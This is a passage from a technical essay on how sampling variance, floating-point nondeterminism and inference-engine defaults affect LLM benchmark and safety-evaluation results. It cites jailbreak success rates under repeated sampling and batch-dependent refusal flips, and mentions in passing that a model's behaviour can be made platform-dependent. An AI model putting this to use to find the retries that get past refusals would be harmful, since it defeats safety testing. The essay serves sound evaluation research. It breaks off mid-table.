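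If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the chance that n independent samples contain none is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who has drawn about 300 samples without a harmful answer can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, and in general the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

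A model that gives the harmful answer 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of never giving it in 300 samples, so a clean record does not show that the behaviour never occurs. If a million users each sent that model the prompt once, about 5,000 of them would get the harmful answer.

How the evaluator spreads the samples also matters. Sampling one prompt 300 times sets an upper limit on that prompt's rate of harm, but sampling 300 prompts once each sets a limit only on the average rate over all such prompts. With one sample each, a prompt that produces harm half the time would go undetected in half of the tests.

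The grader also has to be accurate. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge whether models had refused harmful requests. The judge gave different labels to pairs of identical answers from a Qwen model 3.6% of the time. A grader that inconsistent can't establish a rate of 1% unless a person checks the answers it flags.

### Stochastic CHAOS and the reply to it

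Joshi and colleagues' main argument against deterministic evaluation is that it can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability q, the chance of at least one in k samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1%, someone who uses the "regenerate" button to get 16 answers has about a 15% chance of seeing a harmful one. An evaluator who checks only the greedy answer and finds it harmless would record the risk as zero.

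Their safety experiment compares the two methods on seven open-weight models, using harmful requests in the style of public collections such as HarmBench. Some requests are direct, and others hide the same goal in a story or role-play. For each request, the comparison sets one greedy answer against eight sampled ones and counts an attack as successful if any answer is harmful. These are four of the seven models:

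| Model | Success with one greedy answer | Success with eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

Greedy testing misses a fifth of the measured risk for Phi-2 but almost nine tenths for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the missed share is largest for the models that look safest under greedy decoding.

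These figures may illustrate the argument instead of measuring real models, because the original table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations" and another caption in the paper refers to "simulated values". The comparison also gives the attacker one attempt under greedy decoding and eight under sampling. According to Joshi and colleagues, many of the models also had a success rate close to zero with a single sample, so much of the gap comes from the number of attempts.

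Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B gave answers of more than one type to 5.1% of the requests at temperature zero and to 23.6% at temperature one, so testing only at temperature zero hides a good deal of variation. But sampling did not make the average answer more harmful. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature one, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

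An attacker who can keep trying needs only one compliant answer, whatever the average answer is. Larsen found that 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For the median combination among those 454, an attacker would need only two tries on average. But this figure leaves out most combinations that rarely comply, because one that complies 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 answers.

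Larsen also finds that a single greedy answer is 98.7% reliable for Llama 3.1 8B, where "reliable" means that its label matches the most common label among five greedy answers to the same request. This only seems to contradict Joshi and colleagues, because it shows that repeated greedy answers usually get the same label. The measure is unsuitable for finding rare harm because, even at higher temperatures, a request that produced two harmful answers and three refusals would count as a refusal.

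The evidence in Stochastic CHAOS counts against judging a model by one greedy answer, but not against deterministic arithmetic, because an evaluator can combine batch-invariant kernels with seeded sampling. Three hundred different seeds then give 300 draws from the model's distribution, and a behaviour with a rate of 1% has the same 95% chance of appearing at least once as on an ordinary server. Joshi and colleagues overlook this combination because they define bitwise determinism as including "no sampling". Elsewhere they recommend fixed random seeds for evaluations and accept that bitwise determinism is essential for regression tests, forensic work and some kinds of reinforcement learning.

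Their objection to making identical bits the goal still holds. The variance formulas don't require two runs to match. If one laboratory finds harmful answers in 12% of 300 samples and another finds them in 14% of 300 on different hardware, the results agree within their error bars, even if no two texts are the same. The second laboratory has also added 300 new observations. If it had instead reproduced the first laboratory's outputs bit for bit, it would have confirmed that the first laboratory reported them correctly but learned nothing more about the rate.

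Estimating error bars also takes less cooperation from the server's operator than bitwise determinism does. An outside evaluator can send the same prompt 300 times to the service people use. But requests sent in one afternoon may all run on similar hardware under a similar load, and the answers would then share some rounding errors that averaging would not remove.

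## Does numeric noise behave like sampling variance?

The case for treating numeric noise statistically assumes that each run's errors are independent of those in other runs, so averaging over runs cancels them. Sampling variance has this property by design, because the software draws new random numbers for every answer. Rounding follows a fixed procedure, so evaluators have to measure whether its errors also average out.

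### Twelve configurations of the same model

Yuan and colleagues kept the weights and prompts fixed and changed only the configuration. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more briefly. Each model ran in 12 configurations, covering two types of NVIDIA GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran every configuration in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than BF16.

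The first experiment used greedy decoding and calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
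| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

On three sets of programming problems, the standard deviations were 0.4 to 2.3 points in BF16 and at most 0.8 in FP32. FP16 usually fell in between, but it did little for the reasoning models on AIME'24, where their scores still varied by about 6 points.

Long answers give noise more chances to flip a token. In BF16, both reasoning models produced diverging texts on every AIME'24 problem, and the length of their answers to the same problem typically varied by more than 9,000 tokens. On A100 GPUs, the Qwen-based reasoning model solved 11 to 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, depending on the batch size and number of GPUs, but solved 13 every time in FP32.

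These greedy scores varied about as much as scores from random sampling would. If an evaluator draws one random answer to each of 30 questions, the score has a standard deviation of √(W/30), where W is the average within-question variance from Miller's formula. A W of 0.1 gives 5.8 points, between the BF16 figures for the two reasoning models. The largest possible W, 0.25, gives only 9.1 points, so the 9.15 is probably somewhat high by chance.

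The FP32 result also shows that a repeatable score can be well below a model's sampled average. The FP32 score of 13 out of 30 is 43%, but the same model averaged about 54% when Yuan and colleagues sampled its answers. Its greedy BF16 scores on the A100s averaged 46%, so most of the shortfall seems to come from greedy decoding itself, and FP32 reproduced that shortfall exactly.

### The same test with sampling switched on

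Yuan and colleagues then sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 on six configurations, all with A100 GPUs. They averaged 16 answers per AIME'24 problem for each configuration, or 64 in a second test, and reported the standard deviation of the six averages.

If numeric noise added an error of its own, the six averages should differ by more than sampling alone predicts. For N questions with K answers each, sampling predicts a standard deviation of √(W/(NK)). With 30 questions and an assumed W of 0.1, that is 1.4 points for 16 answers and 0.7 for 64. The reported values for the reasoning models are close to this:

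| | 16 answers per problem | 64 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from sampling alone | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-based model, BF16 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-based model, FP32 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| Llama-based model, BF16 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Llama-based model, FP32 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Yuan and colleagues don't make this prediction, which is calculated from their paper's figures and an assumed W. A second study supports that value of W. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated that the Qwen-based model needs 116 runs of AIME'24 for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus one point. This implies that a single run has a standard deviation of √116/1.645, or 6.5 points, which makes W about 0.13. With that W, the predictions become 1.6 and 0.8 points, and the conclusion stays the same.

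A standard deviation calculated from only six numbers is imprecise. Fu and colleagues give the usual approximation for its standard error, σ/√(2(n − 1)), which is 32% of the true value when n is 6. If the true standard deviation is 0.7, about 95% of such experiments will give a value between 0.3 and 1.2; if it is 1.4, the range is 0.6 to 2.3. All eight values in the table fall inside these ranges, so it means little that the Qwen-based model varied more in FP32 than in BF16 with 64 answers.

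The likely explanation is that numeric noise acts on a sampled answer like an uncontrolled change of seed. A small shift in the probabilities rarely changes which token a given random number selects. When a token does change, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer is effectively a new random draw. Larger rounding errors make the first change happen sooner, but the new answer differs from the original no more than an answer from another seed would.

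Suppose two configurations start from the same seeds, and rounding differences replace a share f of the answers with new draws. The variance between configurations is then about fW/(NK). It reaches the full sampling variance, W/(NK), when every answer changes, and it can't go higher unless one configuration is better on average.

Numeric noise can be too small to change a benchmark score. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46% on AIME'24 in all six configurations, with 16 answers per problem. Six independent sets of random answers would almost never produce the same score, so the configurations must have shared their seeds, and hardly any answers can have changed between them. In BF16, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

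Some of the variation may not come from rounding. In FP32, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% at the three batch sizes with two GPUs, and the same three scores with four GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs also changes the rounding, so if rounding had caused the variation, the scores should have differed between two and four GPUs. It seems more likely that the batch size changed which random numbers each answer received. This is a known weakness of ordinary sampling routines, and LMSYS had to fix it in SGLang.

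Zhu and colleagues repeated an evaluation with new seeds on an unchanged configuration, which is the control missing here. With 64 answers per problem, the Qwen-based model scored 54.4% on AIME'24 the first time and 55.8% the second. The same model's scores ranged only from 54.2% to 55.2% across Yuan and colleagues' six BF16 configurations. Zhu and colleagues also compared running models on one GPU with splitting them across two, and scores differed by less than 2 points in no consistent direction.

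### What Yuan and colleagues recommend

Yuan and colleagues instead conclude from their sampled results that low precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness, and that evaluators who use BF16 may need substantially more runs to reach the same confidence. They attribute the exceptions to the small size of AIME'24, where one answer moves a single run's score by 3.3 points. In their view, the instability remains a dominant factor at typical sample sizes, although averaging can reduce it.

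They argue that the spread must largely reflect limited precision because they compared configurations rather than repeated runs of one configuration. But each average also contains sampling error, which cancels between configurations only if the seeds produce the same answers in both. The MATH-500 results support this better, since all four models varied more in BF16 (0.32 to 0.60 points) than in FP32 (0.03 to 0.33). If the configurations shared seeds, however, this shows that FP32 preserves the seeded answers better, not that BF16 adds error beyond what an evaluator using fresh seeds would already see.

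The paper that introduced LayerCast recommends either averaging several sampled runs or using FP32 for a single greedy run. It also recommends reporting the average answer length and using more runs when the dataset is small and the model runs in a 16-bit format. For greedy runs, it offers LayerCast as an alternative that approximates FP32 but uses less memory.

The reanalysis leaves both parts of the advice valid but removes the reason for extra runs in BF16. The number of runs depends on W and the size of the test. Error bars calculated from fresh random answers already include the seed-like effect of rounding.

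### A few fixed paths instead of fresh draws

Sampling hides how regular the underlying noise is. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty showed this regularity by running a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same text three times, twice alone and once in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps in FP16, the two solo runs always chose the same token. The batched run chose a different token at 62 steps, all of them among the 1,405 where the logit gap was below 0.05.

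The size of the noise was just as regular. In a test of all three number formats, batching flipped 320 tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest nonzero change in the logit gap was exactly 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios match the differences in precision, since BF16 has 3 fewer bits of precision than FP16, which has 13 fewer than FP32. About half the steps in each 16-bit format showed no change, because the error was too small to reach the next representable number. None of the eight other factors tested, including position in the text and the model's uncertainty, changed the typical size of the noise by more than about 30%.

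The noise also disappeared at certain text lengths, such as 512 tokens. Independent random errors would not disappear at particular lengths.

An evaluator who repeats runs on only one type of GPU can measure zero noise and still miss most of the variation. Cooper and colleagues ran three models with greedy decoding, three times on each of three types of GPU. On AIME'24, two of the models gave identical texts every time they ran on the same GPU type, but gave different texts on every problem between GPU types.

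The results for the third model were less clear-cut. Its texts differed in 18% of comparisons on the same GPU type and on 87% of problems between GPU types. On the other three benchmarks, repeated runs on one GPU type differed in 6% to 25% of comparisons because the requests fell into different batches.

Although each flip is fixed for a given configuration, statistics can still predict how often flips occur. Cooper and colleagues measured the logit gap at 2.6 million positions and found that about 1% were within 0.1 of a tie. For x below 0.1, the share of positions with a gap smaller than x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If changing the GPU shifts the gap by Δ, the token flips only when Δ has the opposite sign to the gap and is larger in magnitude, so the chance of a flip is about ½ρ|Δ| per token.

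The median shift in BF16 was 0.063. With ρ at 0.1, this gives each token about a 0.3% chance of flipping and a 1,000-token answer a 96% chance of diverging. With LayerCast's FP32 arithmetic, the shift was about 0.00003, which lowers the answer's chance of diverging to 0.15%. A fuller version of this calculation predicted the measured divergence rates fairly well, with a median predicted-to-measured ratio of 1.5. It also implies that ten times more precision makes flips only ten times rarer, so only exact agreement eliminates the risk.

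### Where the noise does resemble sampling

Fu and colleagues came closer to shared-server conditions in their study of token probabilities by batching each test question with other randomly chosen questions. They tested four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei processor, and found similar variation across all of them. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, mostly because they belonged to tokens with almost no chance of selection. Roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

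When two tokens compete and one has probability p, a small shift Δ in the logit gap changes p by about p(1 − p)Δ. A shift of 0.063 moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 percentage points but a probability of 1% by only 0.06 points. Numeric noise therefore changes probabilities most at the tokens where sampling is least predictable. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong will mostly be unaffected by either.

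Researchers disagree about how the noise depends on batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found less, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference. They used different models, software and measures, so their results may differ only because the effect depends on which kernels the software chooses. Evaluators would be unwise to apply a noise estimate from one setup to another.

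Rounding errors within a single computation may also be correlated. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random matrices and treated the 1,024 outputs as logits. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, batching should have changed which output was largest in 1.36% of BF16 trials, but it did so in none of 10,000. Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated, and attributes 9% of their total covariance in BF16 and 47% in FP16 to correlations between outputs.

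The missing flips are good evidence against the simple model, but the correlation figures are weaker evidence. They are sums of the absolute values of about a million estimated covariances, so even independent errors would produce a total above zero, and Yashwanth gives no baseline for comparison. The experiment also didn't use a language model. Another possible reason for the missing flips is that rounding errors come in steps and are often exactly zero, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found.

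On commercial servers, the batch changes constantly, so each request can take a different arithmetic path. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study of five hosted models, reported that the best and worst of ten runs at temperature zero differed by up to 15 points. Independent errors can produce a gap that large, even though they partly cancel. On a test of 100 college mathematics questions, the model Mixtral-8x7B got 72 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. If each of those 72 were an independent coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would differ by 13 points on average.

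Atil and colleagues also report that scores from 20 repeated runs were not normally distributed. If so, many answers may have changed together, for instance because the server switched between a few configurations. But this evidence is weak, because the reported p-value, below one in a billion, looks far too small for 20 data points.

Independent changes to individual answers largely cancel out when added up. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Changing the number format, GPU or batch size altered individual answers but barely changed overall accuracy.

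### An error that repetition does not shrink

Averaging fails when one configuration scores higher than another even after unlimited sampling. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, split the variance of a score into the variance within configurations and the variance between them. Let C be the variance between configurations in the score that the model would average on a fixed set of questions. If an evaluator uses M randomly chosen configurations, with K answers to each of N questions on every one, then

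Var(average score) = W/(NKM) + C/M.

Claims about new questions also require the question-sampling term from Miller's formula. Raising K shrinks only the first term. An evaluator who uses a single configuration has M = 1, so the full C remains however many times they repeat the test.

Take a test with 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, and again set W to 0.1. This is realistic for some models, since Zhu and colleagues' figures for a 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond imply almost exactly that value. Suppose that configurations differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a number chosen only for illustration. The total error in percentage points is then:

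| Answers per question | All on one configuration | Divided among four configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | not possible |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 0.8 |

An evaluator who samples 16 answers per question on one configuration would estimate a standard error of 0.6 points from the spread of the answers, but the real standard error is 1.6 points. Sampling four answers on each of four configurations uses the same amount of inference and lowers the real error.

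Comparing two models on the same configuration may help, because an effect that shifts both scores equally cancels in the difference. But the models can have near ties in different places, so a kernel that happens to raise one model's score may leave the other's unchanged.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case. In the earlier example with 500 questions and 50 coin tosses, suppose each configuration fixes the 50 results in its own way. Repeated runs on one configuration then give the same total, so W is zero and the variation that looked like sampling variance is now in C, still with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A longer test would reduce this error because the lucky and unlucky answers cancel, but it would not reduce a shift that affects most questions in the same direction.

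The size of C for rounding alone is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues' averages of 64 answers imply that C is at most about 0.6 points for the Qwen-based reasoning model, if W is 0.1 and the answers on different configurations were independent. For the Llama-based model, the same calculation can't rule out a C of 2 points. Both upper limits come from one type of GPU and one inference engine, and *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that score gaps between engines persist when evaluators sample at a temperature of 0.7.

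To estimate C, an evaluator needs a crossed design, in which every question runs on every configuration with at least two differently seeded answers per combination. The evaluator calculates W from the disagreement between those answers, then estimates C by taking the variance of the configurations' average scores and subtracting W/(NK), the part due to sampling.

The repeats within each combination are essential because a question that one GPU gets right and another gets wrong could reflect either a stable difference between the GPUs or random variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination for the same reason, in tests where language models grade the answers. With only one run for each combination of system, question and grader, an evaluator can't tell a consistent interaction between them from random variation.

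The design also needs a lot of data. In the example with 198 questions, six configurations with four answers per question each would detect the 1.5-point effect only slightly more than half the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Sixteen answers per question would raise this to about 93%, but would require about 19,000 answers in total. The estimate of the effect's size would still be rough, because it would come from only six configurations.

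The choice of configurations matters as much as their number. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components of error, which shrink as an evaluator collects more data within one design, from deliberate choices such as the temperature or the scoring method. The effect of a deliberate choice shrinks only if the evaluator averages over several alternatives. Otherwise, the evaluator should report how much the result depends on that choice. Variation in batch size caused by server load is a random component, while using BF16 or a particular engine is a deliberate choice. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs on one specific configuration, such as the one a company serves to its users, has to test that configuration rather than average over several.

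## Does a deterministic mode measure the model people use?

An evaluator who requires bitwise determinism usually has to run the model differently from the company that serves it. Deterministic inference is still largely confined to debugging and verification, according to *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes an alternative to batch-invariant kernels. A score from a deterministic mode may therefore describe a setup that no user encounters. Kadadekar (2026) argues in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that evaluators should treat batch size as an experimental variable. On this view, they should measure refusals with the batch setting and kernels that the operator uses.

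### What the mode changes

Inference engines make many choices that are meant to affect only speed. *Vosti* describes the main ones. A deterministic mode has to fix each choice in advance or make sure it can't affect the result.

| | Ordinary serving | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Kernels** | The engine chooses how to add up each sum to suit the batch | Every sum has one fixed order of addition |
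| **Batch handling** | The engine splits long prompts into chunks whose size depends on the load | The chunk size must not affect the result |
| **Caching** | The engine reuses earlier work when prompts begin alike, and discards it when memory runs short | Reused and recomputed values must match bit for bit |
| **Number format** | Commonly 16-bit, sometimes lower | Usually the same, though an evaluator may choose FP32 to reduce noise |

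Existing deterministic modes don't always produce deterministic results. On the small model Gemma3-4B, *Vosti* found mismatched logits in vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes for every kind of variation tested, including batching and caching. With one attention kernel, logits matched in 193 of 296 batching comparisons in vLLM's deterministic mode and 70 in its ordinary mode. An evaluator could therefore give up the production configuration and still not get determinism.

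When the mode does work, it could affect scores in two ways. It could change the outcome of close calls, making some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. Or it could shift average behaviour, so that one mode keeps scoring higher however many questions the evaluator asks. The first effect is harmless for most purposes, because both modes round the same exact calculation and neither order of addition is the "true" model.

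The pattern of changed answers helps tell these apart. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only in ordinary mode, and c the number it gets right only in deterministic mode. The total scores differ by b − c. If deterministic mode only redraws independent close calls, b − c averages zero and has a standard deviation of about √(b + c). In the earlier 500-question test with 50 coin-toss questions, the modes would disagree on about 25 answers, so a difference of 5 correct answers between the totals would be unremarkable.

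A change of number format is a greater concern than a change of kernel. Kadadekar reports that compressing a model's numbers to fewer bits affected its behaviour much more than batching did. If an evaluator tests 16-bit weights while the operator serves a 4-bit version, the weights themselves differ, not only the order of addition.

### Five engines and a reference

*The Silent Hyperparameter*, by three researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, tests a larger change than switching modes within one engine. The researchers ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five inference engines, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, used FP16 and greedy decoding throughout, and sent one request at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics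 problems:

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 83.9 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 84.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 74.3 |

The DeepSeek model's 16.6-point gap was the largest in the main experiment, and it grew to 17.2 points in a repeat test on another type of GPU. Ollama's final answers differed from the reference on 27% of the problems. Qwen3 30B's best and worst scores on the same benchmark were only 0.09 points apart.

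Hidden defaults explain the biggest gaps. Ollama added a start token, which marks the beginning of the text, even when the researchers supplied finished prompts and used its raw-input setting. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This penalty is a poor fit for step-by-step mathematics, which has to repeat numbers and symbols.

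Switching off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score on Ollama from 61.9% to 73.5%. This matched its score on LMDeploy, where the extra start token was still present. Removing that token raised the LMDeploy score to 78.2%, level with the other engines. Together, the two defaults seem to account for nearly all of the 16.6 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama, removing the start token recovered 8.3 points and switching off the penalty recovered 1.7, which add up to the whole gap from the reference.

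An engine with batch-invariant kernels would still apply the wrong penalty, because none of this is numeric noise. Evaluators can correct such defaults by comparing the exact tokens that enter the model and the decoding settings the engine applies.

The researchers studied numeric drift separately by switching off optimizations one at a time, including prefix caching and CUDA graphs (prerecorded sequences of GPU operations). They also changed how LMDeploy chooses between tokens with identical scores. Across 42 combinations of engine feature, model and benchmark, accuracy rose in 17, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 9, which is the pattern that resampling the answers would produce.

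The largest changes were 3.5 points up and 3.5 points down, both for the DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond. Each is a net change of seven answers out of 198 questions. If rounding had flipped 50 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of about seven.

Averaging over 12 seeds, as the researchers did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, and most of the standard deviations across the 12 runs were exactly zero, so each average usually amounts to a single draw.

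The gaps between engines are more likely to come from the hidden defaults than from rounding. They persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on the other GPU, and the DeepSeek model scored about 61.7% on Ollama in both tests, almost the same as before. In batches of four, transformers, SGLang and vLLM agreed to within 0.25 points on both models.

### Is an 8.9-point jailbreak difference more than chance?

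The same study measured how often adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench got harmful answers. The DeepSeek model's rate varied by 8.9 points between engines, and the researchers concluded that the choice of engine affects security.

The researchers don't give the number of prompts, but JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests. If each engine only re-randomizes the outcomes of close calls, its success rate has a standard deviation of √(W/100), where W is again the average within-question variance. The researchers compared six implementations and reported the gap between the highest and lowest rates. For six independent draws, that gap averages about 2.5 standard deviations and exceeds 4.0 standard deviations one time in 20.

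| Coin-toss requests among the 100 | Average gap from chance | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 5.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 8.0 points | 12.7 points |

A gap of 8.9 points is therefore statistically significant only if fewer than about 20 of the 100 requests were close calls. The success rate on vLLM was 51.8%, which is consistent with many more close calls than that. The gap may be due to chance, but the published figures aren't enough to establish that.

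Hidden defaults could also explain the 8.9-point difference. Two engines gave the DeepSeek model an extra start token, and one of them also applied a repetition penalty. The researchers corrected these defaults in their mathematics and science tests but didn't report a corrected jailbreak test. The difference shows that identical weights can produce different safety results under different software, but not that rounding made the model less safe.

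A better test would correct the defaults and sample 16 answers per request. With 20 coin-toss requests, chance would then produce a gap above 2.3 points only one time in 20.

### Faults that a clean reference run cannot reveal

A deterministic evaluation on a carefully configured server can miss faults in the service people use. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

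*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% at its peak on 31 August, after Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing.

A separate configuration error affected servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

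The remaining bug did involve arithmetic. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the most probable token could differ between them. When Anthropic removed an old workaround for this mismatch, it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, that method sometimes discarded the most probable one. The symptoms also changed with the surrounding operations and with whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

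A deterministic run on a well-configured NVIDIA server would have shown none of this. Its requests would not have passed through the faulty router or the TPU software, and its batch size could have been fixed at one that didn't trigger the arithmetic bug. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness, because an engine that always makes the same mistake is deterministic under *Vosti*'s definition.

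Repeating runs and averaging might not have caught the bugs. If misrouting lowered a request's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the average over all requests would fall by 0.08 points when the error affected 0.8% of them, and by 1.6 points at the peak of 16%. Anthropic's own benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company responded by running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to 32-bit arithmetic.

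Faults can also arise outside the inference system. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding product to three changes that did not affect the underlying model service. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A caching bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. An instruction to write shorter answers also contributed to worse coding; one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from this change. An evaluator who tested the same model through the API would have missed all three problems, so claims about a product need to be supported by tests of the product itself.

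The company that trains an open-weight model may not be the one that serves it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, reports in its *K2 Vendor Verifier* that how well the model calls tools differs significantly between providers. Calling a tool means writing a correctly structured request to outside software. *DiFR* cites results from this project in which some providers' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference, judged by coarse statistics.

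vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar gap. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in one test without a single formatting error, but the first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM gave results that the article calls "broken". Rounding alone is unlikely to cause failures on this scale.

The choice of test affects which faults an evaluator finds. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks that the company now gives providers. The set includes the AIME 2025 mathematics problems because long answers reveal caching bugs and losses from compression that short benchmarks miss. An evaluator who uses only multiple-choice questions could therefore approve a service that fails on long tasks.

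Security researchers have also shown that a model's behaviour can be made to depend on the numeric platform, so a clean result on one platform doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on another.

### Refusals in both modes of one engine

No published study appears to compare a model's overall safety score in the deterministic and default modes of the same engine. Kadadekar comes closest, rerunning 55 combinations of prompt, model and batch condition that had produced a changed score in an earlier experiment. The reruns used vLLM in both its default and batch-invariant modes, with greedy decoding and three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the default mode, 22 labels changed, all of them on safety prompts, while none changed in the batch-invariant mode.

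This is good evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused those flips. But Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they were already unstable, so the result can't show whether a model refuses more often overall in one mode than in the other.

Kadadekar's broader experiments suggest that any difference from batching is small for most models. In the original three-model experiment, batch conditions changed 0.51% of the automatically scored safety labels and 0.14% of those on ordinary tasks. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. This review implies a corrected rate of about 0.16%, though that figure depends on one person's judgement.

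The direction of the flips was inconsistent. Across 127,224 records from 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, a net movement towards refusal of less than 0.1% of records. In a separate experiment that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. Some models were much less stable than others, with up to 2.39% of safety labels changing. The best predictor of these changes was how often batching altered a model's text at all, which an evaluator can measure without a grader.

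The experiment on shared batches found no effect on the overall safety rate, but it could reliably detect only a difference of 4.7 points or more, which is too coarse for many safety claims. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two modes are equivalent, because it may have been too small to detect one.

### Testing the two modes for equivalence

A company could avoid the problem by serving its users in deterministic mode. DeepSeek's batch-invariant kernels show that this is technically possible. An evaluator with the same configuration would then get the same bits as users. Routing errors and product changes could still alter the outputs, but a mismatch with the reference would clearly indicate a fault.

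Where production isn't deterministic, an evaluator can compare the deterministic mode with a sample of as-served runs. The evaluator sends the same n harmful requests once to each, with the same temperature and system prompt. Let b now be the number of requests that get a harmful answer only as served, and c the number that get one only in deterministic mode. The estimated difference and its standard error are

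d = (b − c)/n and SE = √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n].

Before seeing results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Suppose it is 2 percentage points. The modes count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference, d ± 1.645 SE, lies between −2 and +2 points. If the true difference is 2 points or more, the modes will pass this test at most about 5% of the time.

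The required sample depends on how often the two answers disagree. If the modes are truly equal and disagree on a share ψ of requests, the test has an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin δ when

n ≈ 8.56 ψ/δ².

With ψ at 10% and δ at 2 points, n is about 2,150. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Requests | Harmful only as served | Harmful only in deterministic mode | Difference (90% interval) | Result |
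|---|---|---|---|---|
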